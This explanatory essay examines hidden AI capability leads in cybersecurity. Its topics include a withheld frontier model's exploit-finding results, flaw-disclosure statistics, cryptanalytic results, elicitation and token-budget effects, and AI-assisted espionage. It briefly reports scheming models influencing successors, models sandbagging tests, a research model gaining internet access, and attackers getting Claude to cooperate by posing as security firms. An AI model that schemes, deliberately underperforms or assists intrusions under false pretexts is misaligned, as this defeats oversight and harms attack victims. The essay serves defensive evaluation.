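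The primer describes two ways this could end badly. In one, the company uses a "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to help build the next model. The scheming model could use that position to gain resources and influence its successors. In the other, the company's models improve so quickly that it gains enormous economic and political power before anyone outside notices, which could undermine democratic institutions. Staff may also be using versions with weaker safeguards than customers get, including versions trained to comply with every request. The primer proposes tests for scheming before internal use, rules on which employees may use a model, an oversight board, and information sharing with selected government agencies.

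Much of this was speculation in April 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged, because companies said little about internal use. Some evidence has emerged since. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a step it had never taken with an earlier model. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained internet access.

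Acharya and Delaney also worry about theft. They call these hidden models America's greatest technological advantage but also a serious vulnerability, because the models are the first to become useful for cyberattacks or designing biological weapons. A security failure in one model could also carry over into later models that it helps build. Outside auditors can't check how well a company protects a model they don't know about.

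The usual objection is that competition stops companies from holding back their best models for long. A company that does so loses customers to one that doesn't, and rivals and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up within months anyway. Stix and colleagues accept that companies were racing to release models when they wrote, but expect this to reverse as the models become more valuable to use in secret.

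Competition forces a company to sell something better than its rivals sell, but its second-best model may be enough for that. Anthropic kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while it held back Mythos Preview, which was better. By the time a company releases its best model, its staff may already be using the next one. Competition probably limits how long the gap between private and public models lasts, but it doesn't remove the gap, and a few months can be enough to find a great many software flaws.

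### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for this. Anthropic decided to withhold the model mainly because of its hacking ability, although the company's written safety policy did not require it to.

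Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. In one test, CyberGym, a model must reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software from descriptions of them. Mythos Preview reproduced 83% on the first attempt, and Opus 4.6 reproduced 67%. The true difference was probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6. It also suggests that the best models may have nearly reached the highest score the test allows.

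The models differed much more in turning flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, using flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181. According to the system card, the test left out some of the browser's protections, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

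It also found flaws that people had missed for years. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and sat in a line of code that automatic testing tools had run five million times. The maintainers have fixed both.

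Outside tests support the claim about exploits. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

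It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and people who search much harder will find more flaws with almost any good model.

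Anthropic's Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. In June, more than 100 security specialists wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good". Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws "just not true", though the short post gave no comparison.

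Epoch AI suggests that the model was better at finding flaws mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This fits the enthusiasm at large companies, which had thousands of reports to sort, and the muted response from the curl project, which had few flaws left to find.

### When others caught up

According to Epoch AI, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Some people thought GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview almost at once, but they were often looking at scores for an early version, or at tests so easy for both models that the difference hardly showed.

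A model that was seven months ahead of the trend in April 2026 would be level with it in November 2026. Epoch AI's wider range puts that date between July 2026 and May 2027. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) similarly forecast in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. Both estimates imply a much shorter lead than IBM's in differential cryptanalysis, which stayed ahead of published work for sixteen years.

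In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, to a restricted group and Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public. The US government then ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for everyone (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). By October Anthropic was offering its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks.

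### Who got protected first

Holding such a model let Anthropic choose whom to protect first, act on the flaws the model found, and speed up its own research. Some of these advantages last longer than others. Choosing whom to protect first stops mattering once comparable models are widely available. Knowing about a flaw stops being useful once users install a fix. Research progress made with the model's help remains after the model is obsolete.

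Anthropic gave defenders early access through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon Web Services, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Their terms restricted them to security work.

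In June Anthropic offered access to its Claude Mythos model to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. The countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to press reports quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which described them all as friendly to the United States.

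The general public and most software makers got no access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if the number is only 100,000, the 200 on the access list are one in five hundred. Others benefit too, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the fix is safer. But a hospital that runs its own custom software gains much less, as does a company whose supplier wasn't on the list.

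Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would do the most damage. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to choose, but one company still decided which countries and industries could prepare first.

### The test on classified systems

The US government was among those that got an early look. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

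An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which Finley reported. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Warner and the official agree that a test took place and that the model found weaknesses quickly. They differ on whether the model broke in, and the official did not confirm that "almost all" of the systems were vulnerable. Warner was repeating what he had heard from Rudd and might have blurred the difference between finding a flaw and using it. The official had an obvious reason to make the result sound less alarming.

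Neither account describes what the testers gave the model at the start. A model that starts with a system's source code or an account on the network faces a much easier task than a foreign intruder. It is also unknown whether a good human team or another company's model would have found the same weaknesses. But even if the milder account is correct, the agencies learned about flaws in their own systems before a rival had used a comparable model to look for them.

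### What happened to the flaws

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated as serious. Many partners could fix their own products. Flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, were harder to get fixed. Anthropic had been searching more than a thousand such projects itself and had to tell each project's maintainers what it found.

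Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of its open-source findings. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by Alan Coopersmith (2026), gives the May figures for reports, fixes and projects. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May gives the number of findings.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
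| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

Maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Over the same period, the number of flaws found but not yet reported grew from roughly 21,000 to 33,000. However, the November count includes flaws found by other Claude models, and some of the candidates will turn out not to be real.

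Human work limits how quickly the flaws get fixed. Outside security firms reproduce many of them before Anthropic reports them, and maintainers then have to write a fix. In the early months, this took about two weeks for a serious flaw, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic may not know about some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the published figures about five months into the project and could not reconcile them. The dashboard showed 421 fixes, but Anthropic's list of individual findings showed only 202. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. By contrast, specialists hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with 89% of the model's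 ratings in a sample of 198. Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own software, but they also know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Early claims of "thousands" of serious flaws should therefore be reduced, perhaps by nearly half.

Until Anthropic reports the flaws it has found, it in effect holds a stockpile like those that governments keep, though it intends to report every flaw. The risks are similar. A thief could take the list, as the manager at Trenchant took exploit components, or someone else could find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them. A government that wanted to attack could have searched the same code with the same model without reporting any flaws or publishing a dashboard.

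### HAWK and a shortened version of AES

In July Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in the mathematics of two cryptographic designs, rather than in the code that implements them. One was HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or file comes from its supposed sender. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was one of nine candidates left in a NIST competition for new signature standards.

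HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude found, developed and checked a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with it knew theoretical computer science but did not specialize in HAWK's kind of mathematics, and mostly advised it on managing the project.

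The work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target for attackers, fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times less. Anthropic's program should recover a key in under four hours on a large server. The versions meant for real use are still far out of reach. The estimated number of basic computing operations fell from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024, according to The Hacker News (2026).

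The attack affected no deployed systems because nobody had adopted HAWK yet. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The next day the designers confirmed the main finding and withdrew HAWK from the competition. Doubling its parameters would have restored its strength but made it too inefficient to compete, and efficiency was its main appeal. NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

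The other result concerned AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers attack shortened versions to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker must still get the victim to encrypt about 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Real systems use the full cipher, which the attack doesn't break.

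Here too, humans contributed little to the discovery. At first, the model's responses stated that nobody could improve on existing attacks. A researcher set up a system for it to test ideas and sent it a few short messages, mostly telling it to keep looking for something new and difficult. The work took about a week and again cost roughly $100,000. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct.

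Matthew Green, a cryptographer who had no part in the work, assessed both results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026). He called the HAWK attack very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. He considered the AES result a small step beyond work from 2013, with a speed-up that is only theoretical because nobody can run the attack. He also wrote that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. If so, another strong model might have found it soon, and keeping it secret would not have given anyone a lead like IBM's with DES.

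The need to check results also limits the value of a secret discovery. A model may produce many apparent breakthroughs, and its owner can't rely on them without knowing which are real. But this protects defenders least against attacks that can be run, which are the ones they most need protection from. Such an attack is easy to check because it either recovers the key or doesn't, and the HAWK attack passed that test in a few hours. The attacks that are slow to check and remain in doubt tend to be ones that nobody can carry out anyway.

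If NIST had standardised HAWK before the discovery, whoever held the discovery would have had a hidden advantage over everyone who used HAWK. In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people already depend on. The December discoveries about online encryption made that question more pressing.

### Speeding up the developer's own research

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely and averaged about four times. But the company estimated in its system card that its research as a whole was moving less than twice as fast, because new ideas need testing on large numbers of chips and a faster researcher doesn't have more chips. It estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it saw.

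Staff initially reported major discoveries by Mythos Preview, but these also looked less significant when Anthropic investigated. In some cases, the model had competently carried out a person's idea. An outside test was more favourable. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished piece of AI research, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not complete the whole task, partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and had limited time.

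The advantage over competitors is smaller than these comparisons with unaided work suggest, because competitors use AI too. Suppose a developer with a private model progresses at *a* times the unaided speed, while rivals with public models progress at *b* times that speed. After *T* months, the private model has gained the developer

*T* × (*a*/*b* − 1)

months of progress at its rivals' speed. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.3, which are invented figures, six months of private use gains less than one extra month. With *a* = 3 it gains nearly eight.

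For the head start to reproduce itself, so that six months of private use gains another six months, *a* must be at least twice *b*. The runaway lead that Stix and colleagues fear requires something close to this. Mythos Preview fell short, since Anthropic's estimate for it was below two even compared with researchers who had no AI. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model, and it made the estimate in April 2026, before it had seen how much Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.

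## Why published test results can understate what a model can do

An actor can have a hidden capability lead without having a secret model. If two people use the same AI model, the one who is much better at getting work out of it can use it for things the other believes it can't do. *Elicitation* is the work of bringing out what a model can do. It covers the instructions people write, the tools they connect, the computing time they allow and any further training they give the model.

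A test score records what one team got out of a model with one level of effort, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do. Somebody who tries harder may get more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that in 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that on certain tasks, using better methods to draw out a model's abilities made far more difference than switching to a newer version of the model.

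### More computing time

The simplest way to get more from a model is to let it work for longer. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens it can use, which keeps tests affordable and easy to compare. These limits used to matter little, because models soon lost track of the task and wasted any extra tokens. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that, for hacking tasks, this changed with the models released around November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

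In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the same question on tasks other than hacking. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same tools and instructions on five public tests. Each model tried each task ten times and could submit many answers per try. When its context window filled up, it summarised its earlier work. The table compares evaluators' typical compute budget with the larger one used in the experiment.

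| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (jobs done by typed commands) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
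| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains were small on the two software tests because evaluators already use large budgets for them. On the medical questions, even more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The mathematics result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

The scoring also favored the models, because it counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later changed that answer. In half the tries, the model learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The result with feedback is more realistic for hacking, because a hacker can usually see whether an exploit works, while somebody asking a model for medical advice gets no such feedback.

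AISI measures hacking ability with a *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months, and at that rate the increase of 2.8 doublings equals about 13 months of progress. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would reduce the figure to about eight months. Either way, a defender who plans around the low-budget score underestimates the best models by at least seven months of progress, which is how far ahead of the trend Epoch AI put Mythos Preview.

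The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI noted in May 2026 that the longest task in this set would take a person 12 hours, and that the newest models completed nearly all of the longest tasks even at the small budget. These tasks therefore can't show how much more the models could do.

Token budgets cut off the longest tasks first, because those tasks need the most tokens. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could do in a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. One of its simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

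An attacker can easily afford these budgets. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators spend more because they need several tries at each of many tasks to get a reliable average, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

### Instructions, tools and teams of agents

People also get more from a model by improving its scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools, keeps its notes and prompts it to check its work. When two teams each test a different model with their own best scaffold, they are comparing the scaffolds as well as the models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) makes this point and tries to separate the two effects by running five models in three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks.

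A strong model can write a scaffold for a weak one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs of this kind, on puzzles about what other people believe, including people who are being deceived. The scaffolds brought weaker, cheaper models closer to the level of much stronger ones. They helped most where the weak model made mistakes that rules could correct, and they helped less the better the weak model was. Someone with brief access to an excellent model could therefore keep part of the benefit after losing that access.

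Teams of agents are harder to judge. Anthropic's agents found 21 flaws working separately and 266 working together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that teamwork explains less of this increase than the totals imply. The 45 cooperating agents shared a forum and could search anywhere, while the separate agents had to stay in each project's core code. About half of the team's finds came from outside that core code. Inside it, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token.

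The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, though, and the team missed nine that the separate agents found. An evaluator who tried only one method would have undercounted the flaws, even with the method that found more.

None of these experiments trained the models any further. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on examples of the work they want, or train it to stop refusing requests. A score for the model as released doesn't measure what it can do after such training.

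Testers can disagree about what a model is good at. Anthropic's tests suggested that Mythos Preview's great strength was exploiting flaws. Johnson reports that the security company XBOW judged it excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them, and that the model did worse when it couldn't interact with the live website under attack. The two groups used different tasks and tools, so both findings may be right.

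A model may also score below its ability because its developer trained it badly or dishonestly, or because the model itself holds back. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. A high score is still good evidence of ability, but a low score deserves less trust when someone has reason to hold the model back.

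### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, a programming tool that anyone could buy, to break into computer networks. It attributed the work to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

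Until then, public evidence had mostly shown AI helping human hackers. In cases Anthropic identified in June 2025, people were still directing the work. Earlier in November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had described a newer development, malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. In the Chinese campaign, by contrast, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

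The group used Claude, a publicly available model, and mostly standard open-source hacking tools. It built software that connected the tools to Claude and divided the work into small tasks, and it persuaded Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for legitimate security companies. This was elicitation, and no published test of Claude had shown defenders that elicitation could get so far. The group's lead over most defenders lasted at least from September until Anthropic published its findings in November.

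This case calls for caution because the estimate of 80% to 90% rests on Anthropic's interpretation of its own records. Its report names no victims and gives none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that would let other investigators check the account. Anthropic also sells AI for defence, and the same report recommends using it.

The novelty of the attack is also questionable. Most of the targets apparently were not breached. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. The case is much stronger evidence that AI saved skilled hackers a lot of labour than that it let them breach systems they couldn't have breached before. But saving labour matters to defenders, because a company that assumed it was too unimportant for a skilled team's time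 had less reason to feel safe if the team could attack 30 targets at once.

### What Google found in 2026

Google's reports on attackers' use of AI changed quickly in 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mainly described attackers using AI to research targets, write deceptive messages and develop malware faster. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI.

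That exploit got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers, though the attacker still needed a valid password. The flaw was in the program's logic, which had an exception that its developer should not have trusted. Automatic testing tools are good at finding crashes but tend to miss flaws of this kind, so defenders who relied on them had some reason to think their code had fewer flaws than it did.

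The evidence that AI found the flaw is weaker than the evidence that it wrote the exploit. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* bases its "high confidence" on the structure and content of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features suggest that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit.

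Attackers in the May findings also worked on elicitation. Some told the model to act as a security expert. Others experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 past software flaws, which can help a model find flaws it would otherwise miss. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Attackers also pooled accounts and abused free trials to get more access to the best models, so an evaluator who limits a test to the usage an ordinary customer would pay for may underestimate how much an attacker can use a model.

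By September, Google was describing attackers who took over a cloud computer, then used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. A company whose security staff review alerts the next morning would have discovered the attack after it was over.

The biggest change came in November, when Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent to carry out the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). A year earlier, Anthropic had called AI's invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, adds that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly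 adopting AI, including systems of several agents. Defenders could no longer assume that attackers needed a person at each important step. But Google also found that these tools gave up stealth for speed and left many traces, which gives defenders a chance to catch them.

Several security specialists think the alarm has gone too far. In Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes recent AI hacking incidents seriously but objects to the "magical thinking" that an AI able to hack anything will end up controlling everything. Anthropic's chief executive warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it came with no explanation of how the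 attack would work, last or escape the police.

Martin's objection is also valid for test scores. If a score is a lower bound, the true figure may be higher, but that alone doesn't show how much higher. A claim about a particular danger still needs its own evidence. His objection doesn't cast doubt on the measurements or the attacks that investigators have already documented.

### Cheaper models

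Published tests get the most attention when a new model sets a record, but an attacker may do better by running a cheaper model many times. Johnson lists GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, among the cheaper models that did well in XBOW's August 2026 tests.

A model that usually fails at a task can still be likely to succeed if it gets many tries. If it has a 5% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 tries, which would cost $450 at $10 a try. A published score of 5% would make the same model look nearly harmless. In practice, copies of a model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the real gain is smaller, and on some tasks no number of tries will help. A failed attempt against a real target may also alert the defender, which doesn't happen in a test.

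In XBOW's tests, GPT-5.5 without access to a program's source code did better than GPT-5 with access. Keeping code private therefore protects a company less than it did a year or so earlier.

Anthropic noticed the Chinese campaign because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic can monitor, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with downloaded copies or take them back. The model's test results therefore have to remain a safe guide for as long as anyone keeps a copy, even as better scaffolds and cheaper tokens let users get more out of it.

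### Setting a safety margin

An evaluator can start by reporting, with each score, how many tokens and attempts the model had, what tools and feedback it had, and how much the test cost. AISI notes that some organisations now do this, but not consistently. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or limited testing.

A range is more useful than a single number. The bottom of the range is what the model actually did. For the top, the evaluator can look at how fast the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score *y* at the full budget *B* with the score at half of it:

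*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The result, *g*, is the number of points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if the trend continued. The researchers treat a *g* below one point as weak growth. On the hacking tasks, all ten models they looked at had a *g* above one point even at 50 million tokens.

Suppose a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 44% with 50 million (invented figures). Then *g*, the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens, is 4 / 0.301, or about 13 points. An attacker who used 500 million tokens might therefore reach 57%, so the evaluator could report a range of 44% to 57%. If a developer tightens security for any model that reaches 50%, the measured score would not trigger the change, but the top of the range would.

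Choosing the attacker's budget is a matter of judgement. Irregular suggests working out the cost per success, which is the total cost of all tries divided by the number that succeed. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, then rises when the model is mostly wasting tokens on hopeless attempts. The budget at which it is lowest is a reasonable guess at what a criminal would spend, though a state after one particular target might spend far more.

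Extending the line can overestimate a model's score if the curve flattens, as the newest model's did in AISI's 20-hour simulated attack. It can also underestimate the score, because the calculation ignores better scaffolds and further training. An evaluator could check for flattening by running a few tasks at the very large budget, and AISI is developing ways to forecast such results from runs with smaller budgets. To estimate how much later improvements might add, an evaluator could retest last year's model with this year's scaffold. If its score has risen by six points in a year, a model that won't be tested again for six months needs about three more points of margin.

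A margin that is too large also causes problems. With a 40-point margin, the developer in the example would have to restrict every model that scored above 10%, including many that could never reach 50%. Security staff and software maintainers would lose tools they need to find flaws, while attackers could turn to open-weight models. Matt Hartman, a former American cybersecurity official quoted by Johnson, accepts that controls on AI agents mean giving up some capability and speed, but wants to avoid limiting the benefits unnecessarily. If nearly every model fails, the test no longer helps anyone decide which ones to guard most closely.

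Using the same margin for every field would also lead to unnecessary restrictions. A large allowance for extra computing time makes sense for hacking, where scores were still climbing at 50 million tokens. But scores on the medical questions levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens, so the same allowance there would restrict models over an ability that extra tokens don't seem to give them.

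## How outsiders estimate a lead they cannot see

Evaluators can add a safety margin to a test score only if they are allowed to test the model. Outsiders can't test an attack that an agency hasn't admitted to or a model that a company hasn't mentioned. They estimate instead from what the ability would cost, what people stop publishing and how the suspected owner behaves. Where anyone could check, cost estimates were usually wrong by a factor of about ten, which is often good enough. Guesses based on silence or behaviour are harder to score because the truth rarely becomes public.

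### What an attack would cost

In June 1998 Robert Litt, a senior official at the US Justice Department, called it a myth that the government had supercomputers able to crack anything. He said that decrypting a single message had taken 14,000 Pentium computers four months. Five weeks later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built to refute claims like Litt's. The machine had cost less than $250,000 and taken less than a year to build.

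Litt's figure may well have been accurate, but it was for Pentiums, which are general-purpose chips. EFF used custom chips that together tried 88 billion keys a second. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier remarked in *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) that no one used Pentiums to break DES except as a demonstration. A machine in a locked room is also easy to hide. Whitfield Diffie said in EFF's announcement that earlier record-breaking searches had used huge numbers of computers across the internet, and that nobody could hide such an effort or use it against real secret messages.

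EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the 2^56 possible keys. Trying them all at that speed would take about nine and a half days, so an average search would take nearly five. In January 1999, EFF combined its machine with a worldwide network of computers and found another key in under 23 hours (EFF 1999).

Schneier called the outsiders' cost forecasts "dead-on", which is slightly generous. Wiener estimated in 1993 that a million-dollar machine could find a DES key in three and a half hours. By Schneier's figures, EFF's machine cost $220,000 and took four and a half days on average, so a million dollars' worth of these machines would take about 24 hours, nearly seven times Wiener's estimate. Schneier thought better engineering would make the machine at least five times faster, which would close most of the gap. Even without that improvement, the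 open literature was far closer to the truth than the Justice Department was.

None of this proved that a government had such a machine, but Schneier thought it reasonable to assume that any country with an intelligence budget had one, probably about a hundred times faster. His assumption combined a calculation of what governments could afford with a guess about what they wanted.

A group of academics made the same kind of argument about the NSA in 2015, with better evidence. Many computers set up secure connections using Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which relies on a large prime number. Many servers used the same few primes, and most of the work in the best published attack has to be done only once per prime. The group estimated that this work would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a common 1024-bit prime. An updated version of their paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan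 and colleagues, 2019), lowered the estimate to about $13 million for hardware that could do the work for one prime a year.

Adrian and colleagues compared the estimated cost with budgets that Edward Snowden had leaked. The American codebreaking programme, which includes the NSA, had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012. The 2013 budget request raised two of its codebreaking items by more than $100 million each, to $247 million and $360 million. They warn that estimates of this kind are often wrong by a factor of ten, but even $130 million would have fitted within either item.

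Another team later tested one of their estimates. They had predicted that the computation for a 768-bit prime would take 37,000 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), but in 2016 the other team did it in about 4,900. The software had improved, and the prediction had left out a better method for one step. Both revisions were downward, and I expect that is usual, since careful estimators count only the methods they know.

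The $13 million estimate could still be too low, because it assumes special chips would make one step 80 times cheaper, as they might for a related problem.

Leaked documents suggest, but do not prove, that the NSA broke the key exchange. They show the agency decrypting traffic from VPNs, the encrypted links that connect organisations' staff and offices, just by listening. The process needed the same inputs as a break of the key exchange, and it seemed to work on many VPNs regardless of who owned them. But another document mentioned software planted in routers, and Adrian and colleagues concede that the agency may have had another way to decrypt the traffic.

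A small budget can also be evidence against a suspected lead. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) noted in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that the NSA's work on quantum computers was only part of a $79.7 million programme. They argued that the agency would have been spending far more if it had been close to a working machine.

### Missing papers

In 1940 two young Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. They published the result in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then in the air force, looked through the foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh for responses and found none. The leading American and British fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

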